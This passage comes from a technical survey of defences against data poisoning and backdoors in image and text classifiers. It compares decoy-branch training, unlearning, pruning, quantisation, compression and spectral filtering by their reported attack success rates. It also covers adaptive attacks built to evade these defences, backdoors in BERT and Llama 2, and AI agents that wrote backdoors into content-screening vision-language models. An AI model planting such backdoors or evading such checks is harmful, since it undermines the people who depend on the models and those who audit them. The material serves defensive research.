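| On a blurred background | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| On land | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the size of the gradient on the main model's log-odds, which would be 0.50 in every row in ordinary training. The main model therefore learns little from birds whose label the background already predicts correctly and a lot from birds whose background predicts the wrong label.

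The mathematical justification assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They used pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A token at the start of the second sentence usually indicated the label, and another at the end showed whether the first token was reliable or random. When the first token was random, the trained main model gave the class it indicated a probability of 22.5%, below the 33% expected if the model ignored the token. The main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes, and it kept doing so when used alone. Training the main model to set the bias-only model's weight for each example raised the probability to 34.5%.

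This approach needs someone to identify the shortcut. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead used a small language model to find it. This weak model had 4 million parameters, and the main model had 110 million. They examined 1,000 training pairs that the weak model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted a contradiction for 46% of them, and almost all of those pairs contained a negative word such as "not". Other researchers had already found this shortcut by hand.

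Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It fell from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary pairs, and from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs that share words and where the second sentence does follow. Word overlap is a real clue in those cases, and the main model had learned to use it less. Adding the ordinary loss back in raised accuracy on ordinary pairs to 83.3% but lost about half of the gain on the misleading pairs.

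Sanh and colleagues also added a token indicating a label to every training pair. As the token came to match the correct label in nearly all pairs, the main model's accuracy fell too, because few examples remained in which the token was misleading. A trigger also nearly always matches the training label when it appears, but it does less damage because most training images have no trigger. The main model can learn the classes from those images and only has to avoid learning from the triggered ones.

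### Denoised product of experts for text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the product of experts to backdoors in text classifiers in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. They train a decoy, a copy of the language model's first few layers, together with the full model. Because triggered texts have the wrong labels and the decoy does not completely absorb all of them, they add a technique for learning from noisy labels. One choice is R-Drop, which penalises a model if its prediction changes when training switches off different random neurons.

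The hardest trigger in their tests was a sentence structure, planted in 20% of the training texts. The attack success rates (ASRs) with BERT were:

| Task | No defence | Model trained on clean data | Product of experts | Product of experts with R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.8% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Offensive tweets | 98.6% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| News topics | 99.8% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |

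A model that had never seen the trigger scored 25.2% on film reviews, so the 23.0% there is not a sign of a surviving backdoor. Both figures are probably high because rewriting a review to fit an odd sentence pattern obscures some of its meaning. The 11.3% for news topics is about twice the clean model's rate, so some of the backdoor may remain there. Label smoothing, another noise technique, cut that figure to 0.05%, but no technique was best in every test.

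The noise technique also improved clean accuracy. With a rare word as the trigger, adding R-Drop to the product of experts raised accuracy on news topics from 89.8% to 94.9%. The defence also worked on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, where the ASR was at most 8.9% on tweets and 19.5% on film reviews. All the attacks changed the labels, so these results don't show whether the defence works against clean-label triggers.

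Liu and colleagues choose settings without clean data by building a substitute validation set from the training texts. They treat a text as poisoned if the decoy predicts its label with high confidence and the main model gives that label a low probability, and as clean if the pattern is reversed. This is safer than choosing settings by accuracy on held-out poisoned data, as CBD does, but it works only if the decoy has learned the trigger.

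### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, use no second model. They rely on the speed at which a network fits poisoned images to find a few of them, then train the network to unlearn those:

1. For 20 epochs, the network trains with a modified loss. When the loss on an image falls below 0.5, which means that the network gives its label a probability above about 61%, training reverses and pushes the loss back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones drop so quickly that they end up below it.
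2. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. The network trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to regain accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, training lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it on those set aside.

With BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% without the threshold. Unlearning is just as important. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%, because about 4,500 poisoned images remained. Unlearning the same 500 images reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%.

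Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 7.7% with the defence in place. The defence did worse against Blend (16.2%), Dynamic (18.5%) and an attack that builds its trigger from ordinary image features (29.8%). At a poisoning rate of 70%, Blend and Dynamic succeeded more than 60% of the time. Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

A dataset with no poison causes a different problem, because the method still sets aside 500 images and unlearns them. Li and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data, 88.4% compared with 89.1%. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) measured 72.7%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary training, using the settings recommended for poisoned data. They suspect that Li and colleagues used different settings for clean data. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to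 use the same settings for both, so the 72.7% figure is more relevant.

### Trapping and Removing

Trapping and Removing, which Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026, builds the decoy into the network. A short side branch runs from the image to the classifier, parallel to the main branch, and both share the final layer. In WRN-16-1, a compact image network, the side branch has only two convolution blocks. Each block contains an attention map, which amplifies the regions of the image that matter most to the prediction. After training, the defender deletes the side branch.

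Zhu and colleagues first checked whether such a branch picks up triggers. Before training, the error signals reaching the two branches were about equal. Within six epochs, the side branch's signal on poisoned images was more than 20 times the main branch's under BadNets and more than 1,000 times under SIG, while on clean images the two stayed about equal. But without further measures, the main branch later learned the trigger too, and the ASR averaged 91% over five attacks.

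The network's prediction during training is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. The main branch's weight is

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_side),

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, so the less certain branch gets more weight. Suppose that the side branch has learned to recognise an easy picture of a frog and its entropy is 0.2 bits, while the main branch is unsure and its entropy is 1.8 bits. The main branch then gets a weight of 0.9, and training pushes it to learn the frog as well. This returns easy but genuine features to the part of the network that the defender will keep.

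The same rule would also push the main branch towards the trigger. Four extra losses counteract this:

- **Features:** a penalty when the two branches have similar features for the same image.
- **Predictions:** a reward when the two branches make different predictions.
- **Repulsion:** a penalty when a branch's features resemble the other branch's average for that label in the previous epoch.
- **Inertia:** a reward when the side branch's features resemble its own average for that label in the previous epoch.

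Repulsion and inertia give the training a memory. Without them, the branches only have to differ, and the main branch can take over a complicated trigger while the side branch moves on to something else. Zhu and colleagues removed one loss at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured these ASRs:

| Loss removed | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% |
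| Features | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% |
| Predictions | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% |
| Repulsion | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% |
| Inertia | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% |

The defence often still works against simple triggers when one of its four parts is removed, but it needs all four against WaNet and Dynamic. The branch weights matter mainly for clean accuracy. With BadNets and equal fixed weights, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. Fixed weights of 0.9 for the main branch and 0.1 for the side branch raised clean accuracy to 88.7%, but the ASR rose to 92.3%. The entropy rule, which gives more weight to the less certain branch, achieved about 90% clean accuracy and 0% ASR. Reversing the rule still gave 88.8% clean accuracy and 0% ASR, so much of the benefit seems to come from setting the weights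 separately for each image.

Zhu and colleagues ran all the published tests themselves, including those of rival defences. The averages at a poisoning rate of 10% were:

| Data and network | Attacks | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.54% | 0.44% | 94.50% | 93.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 | 96.18% | 0.01% | 75.22% | 74.36% |
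| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 7 | 91.29% | 0.07% | 96.90% | 96.14% |
| ImageNet, pretrained vision transformer | 1 | 97.27% | 0.08% | 81.55% | 81.79% |

The CIFAR-10 attacks included four clean-label ones, among them Narcissus, which succeeded 0.27% of the time. In the same tests, the average attack success rate was 28.2% with Anti-Backdoor Learning. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data with WRN-16-1, Trapping and Removing reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training.

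Some of these ASRs are lower than ordinary errors alone would produce. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the defended ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.1%, which should give an ASR of about 0.7% by the same calculation as for CBD, but the measured ASR was 0.00%. The main branch has probably learned that the trigger rules out the target class, and so still uses the trigger. Zhu and colleagues show a poisoned training image that the main branch assigned, with near certainty, to a class that was neither the true class nor the target.

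The model might therefore classify a stop sign with a yellow square as "give way" instead of "speed limit". Zhu and colleagues report two scores, clean accuracy and attack success rate, and neither would reveal this error, but accuracy on triggered images, measured against their true labels, would. Anti-Backdoor Learning may overcorrect in the same way, since its last stage raises the loss on the attacker's label without teaching the right one. The product of experts that gave the indicated class 22.5% instead of 33% also overcorrected.

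### Attacks designed against the side branch

Zhu and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. In each, the attacker trained a substitute network and used it to calculate faint noise for the poisoned images, with a different aim each time:

| Aim of the noise | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep predictions on poisoned images uncertain | 99.99% | 0.00% | 94.49% |
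| Keep the side branch from learning the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% | 94.16% |
| Make poisoned images' features resemble clean ones | 80.84% | 1.90% | 90.03% |

The second attack, the most direct, worked fairly well on the attacker's own network, where it held the side branch's attack success rate to 55.6%. But when the defender trained a new network on the same images, the noise did not transfer, and the side branch learned the trigger early, as usual. CBD's adaptive test had the same limitation, so neither experiment shows what happens when the decoy misses the trigger.

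In tests of branch size, the defence stopped WaNet and Dynamic only when the side branch had its standard two blocks and an attention map. WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) was 1.3% with this branch, 81.7% with one block, 80.4% with three, and 81.4% with two blocks but no attention map. Dynamic's ASR was 1.1% with the standard branch and between 65% and 88% with the others. BadNets stayed at 0% throughout. A branch that is too small cannot reliably learn a complicated trigger. If the branch is too large, it learns the trigger so confidently that its entropy drops, and the weighting rule then makes the main branch learn the trigger as well.

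Zhu and colleagues recommend matching the branch to the main network and adjusting it when new attacks appear. But they could see which size worked because they had the trigger. A defender without the trigger sees about the same clean accuracy at every size, between 88.0% and 88.9% for WaNet. An attacker who knows the standard design could look for a trigger that is too complicated for the branch, which may be easier than finding noise that works on an unknown network.

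### Trap and Replace

Trap and Replace, the 2022 method by Wang and colleagues, has a similar name and abbreviation but works differently. It has no parallel branch. The decoy is the last part of the network itself, and the defender replaces it instead of deleting it:

1. The defender splits the network into a large *stem*, which computes features, and a small classification *head*, which assigns labels.
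2. A second head, which reconstructs the image from the stem's features, trains alongside the classification head on the poisoned data.
3. The defender discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on a small set of trusted images.

The reconstruction task makes the stem keep the details of the picture, including the object under the trigger. An ideal information bottleneck instead discards the true class of stamped images, as in the earlier ten-class example, so a new head can't recover that class from the features that remain.

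Wang and colleagues tested this with a faint trigger on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the head without the reconstruction task, the ASR was 99.99%. Giving reconstruction a weight of 1 in the loss cut the ASR to 53.8%, and a weight of 10 cut it to 0.7%. Over ten attacks, the ASR averaged 4.8%, but clean accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 88.5% without a defence.

The size of the decoy matters here too. When the decoy head was only the final layer, the Blend attack succeeded 97.4% of the time, because the backdoor had spread into the stem. The attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with a three-layer head and 3.0% with a five-layer head. But with five layers, clean accuracy fell to 75.0%, because 2,500 trusted images were too few to train such a large head well.

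Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive test using an existing attack that plants the backdoor in the middle layers, where replacing the head should not remove it. In one version, the ASR was 90.6% when they replaced only the head and 4.6% when they used the full method. However, the attacker had not optimised the trigger against the reconstruction task.

### Why pretraining makes separation easier

A pretrained network already represents objects well when it first sees poisoned data, so it needs only small changes to classify clean images. The trigger is the main new thing to learn, and a small decoy branch can learn it without learning much else. A network trained from scratch has to learn edges, colours, objects and the trigger at the same time, and the decoy branch learns whichever of these are easy.

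Zhu and colleagues plotted the features that two ResNet-18 networks extracted from CIFAR-10 images, some of them poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images lay in a fairly isolated region in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with the clean images in the network that started from random weights. This difference may explain why the first few layers of a pretrained language model are a good enough decoy for text, while image networks trained from scratch need extra losses.

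Zhu and colleagues also report that branch size hardly mattered when they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. A branch of one transformer block gave an ASR of 2.7%, and larger branches gave less than 0.1%. But that test used BadNets, and branch size made no difference against BadNets in networks trained from scratch either. A fairer comparison would use WaNet or Dynamic in both settings. The argument also assumes that the pretrained network is clean, and a defender who downloaded it may not know whether it is.

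### Choosing between them

| Method | What it assumes about the unwanted feature | What it costs | What happens when the decoy learns genuine easy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Easier than the real feature, with some training images that contradict it | Training a second network | The main network gets little practice on easy images |
| Denoised product of experts | Simple enough for a few layers | A small extra model during training | The main model relies less on clues that are easy but correct |
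| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Networks fit triggered images first, and they share one target class | Less than 10% more training time | The network unlearns clean images |
| Trapping and Removing | A side branch of the chosen size learns it early | About 27% more training time | The weighting rule returns most of these features, but the target class suffers |
| Trap and Replace | It stays in the head if the stem has to reconstruct the image | Trusted images, about 5% of the training set | The new head relearns them, as far as the trusted images allow |

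The last column matters because a small model cannot distinguish a trigger from a lemon's colour. If a product of experts gives the decoy every lemon and lime that colour can identify, the main model learns mostly from the few unusual fruits left. The damage varies widely in practice. Liu and colleagues found that their method did not reduce accuracy on any of the three text tasks when the data was clean, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced it by 17 points in Wang and colleagues' test.

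With Trapping and Removing, the side branch learns to assign almost every image to the target class, including images that belong to it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class fell from 90.8% to 84.4%, the largest drop of any class, although average accuracy hardly changed.

A defender with a few thousand trusted images has good reason to use Trap and Replace, because the final layers then never learn from poisoned data. For fine-tuning a text classifier without trusted data, the denoised product of experts is the natural choice. For training an image network from scratch without trusted data, Trapping and Removing has the best reported results, but a defender should not rely on a single branch size. Training with several sizes and comparing the main branches' predictions on the training images could help. If one main branch gives a group of images the same label and another spreads them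 over many classes, those images may contain a trigger.

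## Pruning the network and compressing the input

An information bottleneck compresses a network's representation. To engineers, "compression" more often means shrinking the network itself, by deleting neurons or storing weights with fewer digits, or saving images in a smaller file format such as JPEG. These methods are meant to save memory and computing time, but they can also damage a backdoor.

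### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues noticed that images with a trigger activated neurons that stayed quiet on ordinary images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, based a defence on this observation. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task only if it has spare capacity, and that the quiet neurons are the likely place for it. The defender needs the finished network and some clean images:

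1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons one at a time, quietest first, until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

Deleting neurons from one layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A defender without the trigger cannot tell when this happens, so they have to keep deleting neurons until accuracy falls.

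Fine-tuning alone is less reliable. A neuron that outputs zero for every clean image receives no gradient, so training on clean images leaves its weights unchanged.

Pruning alone fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who trains the network can arrange this, which leaves the defender deleting neurons that do nothing. On the face recogniser, the backdoor then survived until clean accuracy was below 23%. But shared neurons are active on clean images, so fine-tuning does change them. Combining the two steps therefore covers both cases, as these ASRs show:

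| Task | Where the backdoor is | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Quiet neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Quiet neurons | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Quiet neurons | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

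The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Later results are less encouraging. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) found that fine-pruning could not stop its attack while preserving clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet subset. *CatBack* (2025), which attacks classifiers of tabular data, found that deleting up to 90% of neurons and then fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one type of network on small two-class tasks but not on large datasets. Both papers propose new attacks, and researchers who design an attack have a reason to make sure it survives well-known defences. Fine-pruning is the third most common baseline in the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

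*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested several ways of choosing what to prune from a film-review classifier. Against a trigger made of a sentence structure, the ASR was 41.7% with fine-tuning alone and 31.7% with the best pruning method. Pruning may have removed more than half of the backdoor's effect that remained after fine-tuning, since a model not trained on such a trigger had an ASR of 25.2% on film reviews in the earlier tests of the denoised product of experts.

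With clean-label triggers, the backdoor may end up in shared neurons even if the attacker does nothing to put it there. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and found no consistent drop in the ASR before clean accuracy had fallen by four points. It argues that a network learns a clean-label trigger with the neurons that already recognise the target class, so pruning neurons that are quiet on clean inputs does not remove the backdoor. It did not test fine-tuning, which it predicts would only restore clean accuracy. That prediction needs testing, because fine-tuning was the step that removed backdoors from shared neurons in the 2018 experiments.

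### Pruning with an information bottleneck

Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used a bottleneck to decide which neurons to delete. They applied it between neighbouring layers, so that each layer h_i minimises

γ I(h_i; h_{i−1}) − I(h_i; Y).

In practice, each neuron gets a noisy factor with the penalty ln(1 + μ²/σ²), which Chang and colleagues later used on text.

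This penalty favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones. Two neurons that each have μ²/σ² = 9 have a total penalty of 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6. If one neuron has a ratio of 18 and the other has 0, the total is ln 19 ≈ 2.9, and the program can delete the second neuron. Dai and colleagues wanted to save memory and computation. They did not address robustness to attacks, which they considered a separate subject.

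Fine-pruning evaluates neurons on clean images that the defender trusts, while this method evaluates them by how well they help predict the training labels. If an attacker has poisoned those labels, a neuron that detects the trigger helps predict them. However, the noisy factor is the same for every image, so a neuron that responds to 1% of images can have as large a penalty as one that responds to all of them, even though it helps with far fewer labels. The method might therefore delete a rare trigger that an ordinary variational bottleneck would keep, but it would be just as likely to delete a rare genuine pattern.

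### How much spare capacity a backdoor needs

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a theorem about spare capacity in binary classifiers. They define *memorisation capacity* as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

If a linear classifier has one weight per pixel, and one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every ordinary image, then changing the weight on that pixel has no effect on how ordinary images are classified. If an attacker adds mislabelled images in which the pixel is white, training can fit them by changing that one weight. More generally, if images have d pixels but ordinary images vary in only s independent directions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s.

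Manoj and Blum proved that a dirty-label backdoor is possible if the capacity for images with the attacker's triggers is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. The number of poisoned examples that suffices for the attack does not depend on the amount of clean data, which is consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found in language models.

The theorem suggests that a network would be immune if it were small enough relative to its task. In one example, the correct rule switches between two labels s times along a line, and the learner can use rules with up to d switches. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. A small network with an easy task can therefore have more capacity for a backdoor than a large network with a hard one.

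Image classifiers probably have spare capacity even after heavy pruning. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which leaves many directions a trigger could use. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an attacker fitted both the ordinary task and the backdoor into about 3% of the last convolutional layer's neurons for traffic signs and 15% for speech. A network too small to learn a trigger would probably classify poorly.

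Limiting a classifier's capacity could still help detect poisoned data. Manoj and Blum proved that a linear classifier with a suitable limit on its weights cannot fit the training set perfectly if the trigger changes the image only slightly and there are enough poisoned examples. The remaining errors can indicate poisoning, but ordinary labelling mistakes in real datasets also leave errors. The theorem does not cover clean-label attacks, because it assumes that the attacker's examples have the wrong label.

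### Storing weights with fewer bits

*Quantisation* rounds a network's weights, usually from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, applied it to ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor:

| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% |
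| GTSRB | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% |

Rounding to 4 bits on CIFAR-10 harmed performance on the ordinary task far more than it weakened the backdoor. The 8-bit results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the PyTorch function Pandey and Ye used does not, by default, round convolutional layers, which make up almost all of ResNet-18.

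Quantisation can also interfere with detection. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, found the backdoor in both 32-bit networks but missed it in both 8-bit networks. On CIFAR-10 at 32 bits, the reconstructed trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 over all classes. At 8 bits, the reconstructed triggers for every class had a size of 27.9, which suggests that the search was no longer getting useful gradients. Pandey and Ye recommend checking for backdoors before quantising.

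That advice is sound but incomplete, because some backdoors start working only after quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced an attack of this kind, and its attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% at 8 bits. The ASR of an ordinary backdoor also stayed above 90%. A defender should therefore test the network before and after quantising, with a detector that works at each precision.

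### Backdoors written into the weights

An attacker who has the finished network can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by editing the weights directly. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about 3% at most. No defence that filters the training data or changes the training objective can prevent this, because the attacker acts after training. Such defences include the information bottleneck, the deliberately backdoored network in CBD and the decoy branches.

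Defences for finished models still apply, but fine-pruning did badly. At an accuracy loss of 5%, the edited networks still had an attack success rate of at least 81%. Fine-pruning also did badly against backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning, which kept a success rate of 69% to 80% on SVHN and 93% to 98% on CIFAR-10. The edited backdoors were therefore harder to remove than the poisoned ones on SVHN but easier on CIFAR-10.

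Two papers from November 2026 show that this threat now extends to larger models. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors in the dormant neurons of AI agents. It notes that such neurons are natural candidates for pruning, though this does not establish that any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents wrote backdoors into vision-language models without any training. Some of these models screen images for unsafe content. Quantisation either left the backdoors working or ruined the models' ordinary answers.

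Inspecting the weights worked better. An AI agent that could read the weights but not run the models flagged every edited model and none of the unedited ones. The agents that planted the backdoors had to preserve the models' ordinary behaviour, but they did not have to hide their edits from an audit. Hong and colleagues tried to avoid unusual weights, and their own statistical check could not readily identify the edited networks. They doubt that any tool could find every backdoor, and suggest that outside firms that train networks should supply a cryptographic proof that they did so as agreed.

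### What a compressed network forgets

Compression can also make a network worse on rare examples while its average accuracy hardly changes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average:

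| Network | Accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| Unpruned, 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

At a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance, so the effect of light pruning is small. Heavy pruning has a larger effect, and the classes that got worse declined more on average than the others improved.

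Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, which is true when the comparison is with 90% pruning. But 8-bit quantisation affected more classes than removing 30% of the weights, even though the two networks had the same accuracy.

They also looked at images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.3% of ImageNet's test images. The unpruned networks were right on only 39.8% of them, compared with 76.8% overall. Volunteers judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects. Some of what a network loses through pruning is therefore noise that it should not have learned.

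The rest matters for shortcuts, because the examples that contradict a shortcut are usually rare. A short calculation shows why they are vulnerable. Suppose that 95% of the training images fit the shortcut and 5% contradict it, and that training has minimised the average loss. The gradients of the two groups then cancel:

0.95 g_common + 0.05 g_rare = 0.

The rare group's gradient is therefore 19 times as large as the common group's, and a small change to the weights can alter its loss 19 times as much. If the network fits every training image perfectly, both gradients are close to zero, and the change in loss depends instead on how steeply each group's loss rises as the weights move away from the optimum. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies these two factors, gradient size and curvature, as the main causes of uneven damage, and offers a retraining method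 that largely repairs it.

The earlier calculation with a higher penalty on complexity also predicted that a network would lose rare genuine patterns. But Hooker and colleagues did not measure whether pruning changes reliance on shortcuts, so that link remains an inference. A defender can check for it by comparing a network's worst-group accuracy before and after pruning.

Later work mostly supports the finding but narrows it. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), moderate pruning of image networks does not necessarily increase bias, but heavy pruning does for some groups, and pruning was riskier than quantisation in two comparisons on language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantisation changed 5% to 13.6% of a language model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although overall accuracy fell by less than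 2%.

The main dispute is about what causes the uneven damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions from tabular data, and found that most of the damage came from a recipe that prunes layer by layer, and that a defender can avoid this part of the damage. The paper does not dispute the results for large image networks, where the usual software leaves the first layer unpruned.

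### Saving the images in a lossy format

Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and many invisible triggers consist of exactly this kind of detail. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested what happens when all the images, clean and poisoned, go through the same lossy compression before training. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and eight classes of CelebA, with two conventional formats, JPEG 2000 and BPG, and three that use neural networks. These are the ASRs for ResNet-18 with one of the neural formats, Mbt-2018:

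| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 42.3% | 32.7% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 72.3% | 79.0% |
| Trigger adapted to compression | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FTrojan's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was close to 10%, which is what a classifier with no backdoor would score if the count included images from the target class. WaNet remained more effective, probably because warping moves whole shapes as well as fine detail. Its ASR also depended on the network, and was only 16.7% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller MobileNetV2. Clean-label triggers were fragile too. Narcissus, for example, had an ASR of 17.3% on GTSRB.

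The conventional formats gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With JPEG 2000, the attack success rate was 12.4% for FTrojan and 75.1% for WaNet, but 99.6% for the adapted trigger. Clean accuracy with the adapted trigger was 92.9%, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

The adapted attack assumes that the attacker controls how the poisoned images are first saved, but a defender can compress them again to try to remove the trigger. When Li and colleagues did this with JPEG on GTSRB, two versions of the adapted trigger still succeeded 95.7% and 88.9% of the time at the default quality of 75, and 79.6% and 73.3% of the time at a quality of 50. Fine-pruning did not remove the backdoor either.

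A simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained to detect poisoned images from their frequencies did somewhat better. Its balanced accuracy was 71% on one version of the trigger and 87% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. But its accuracy fell to 60.5% when they trained it on one version and tested it on the other.

Compressing every image takes little computation and weakens many existing invisible triggers, so it is still a worthwhile precaution for a defender who collects data from strangers. It is unlikely to help against a bold patch like the yellow square or a background of water, because lossy formats preserve the large shapes and colours that people can see.

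## Filtering the data and retraining on trusted examples

An information bottleneck selects features using only the training images and their labels, so a shortcut or a trigger can seem useful for predicting the labels. A defender can instead try to remove the misleading examples before the final training run, or use trusted examples from outside the training set.

### Spectral signatures

A network trained on poisoned data tends to exaggerate the trigger in its representations, because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label. Among the images labelled "cat", the stamped dogs therefore end up some distance from the real cats, all in roughly the same direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this observation:

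1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. For each label, take the representation of every image with that label and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images of each label, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.
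6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The third step finds the trigger only if the trigger causes the most variation in the class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned image is a distance Δ from the average clean one, the poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between them. With ε = 5% and Δ = 6, that is 1.71. If clean images have a variance of at most 1 in any direction, the filter will pick a direction close to that line. With Δ = 2, the poison adds only 0.19, and a natural difference, such as between black and white cats, can easily add more.

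Tran and colleagues proved that the filter separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε. Here Δ is the distance between the two groups' means, ε is the poisoned fraction of the class, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The distance needed for this guarantee rises from about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned to about 24σ when 1% is, though the filter can succeed at shorter distances.

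In their tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate (ASR) still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets". Because the defender does not know the target class, they have to remove images from every class, which discards about 3,500 clean images when 250 are poisoned.

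An attacker can defeat the filter by keeping the poisoned images close to the target class in the network's representation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack, with 100 poisoned images in a class of 800. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Researchers still build on the filter. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

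### Scoring words by their labels

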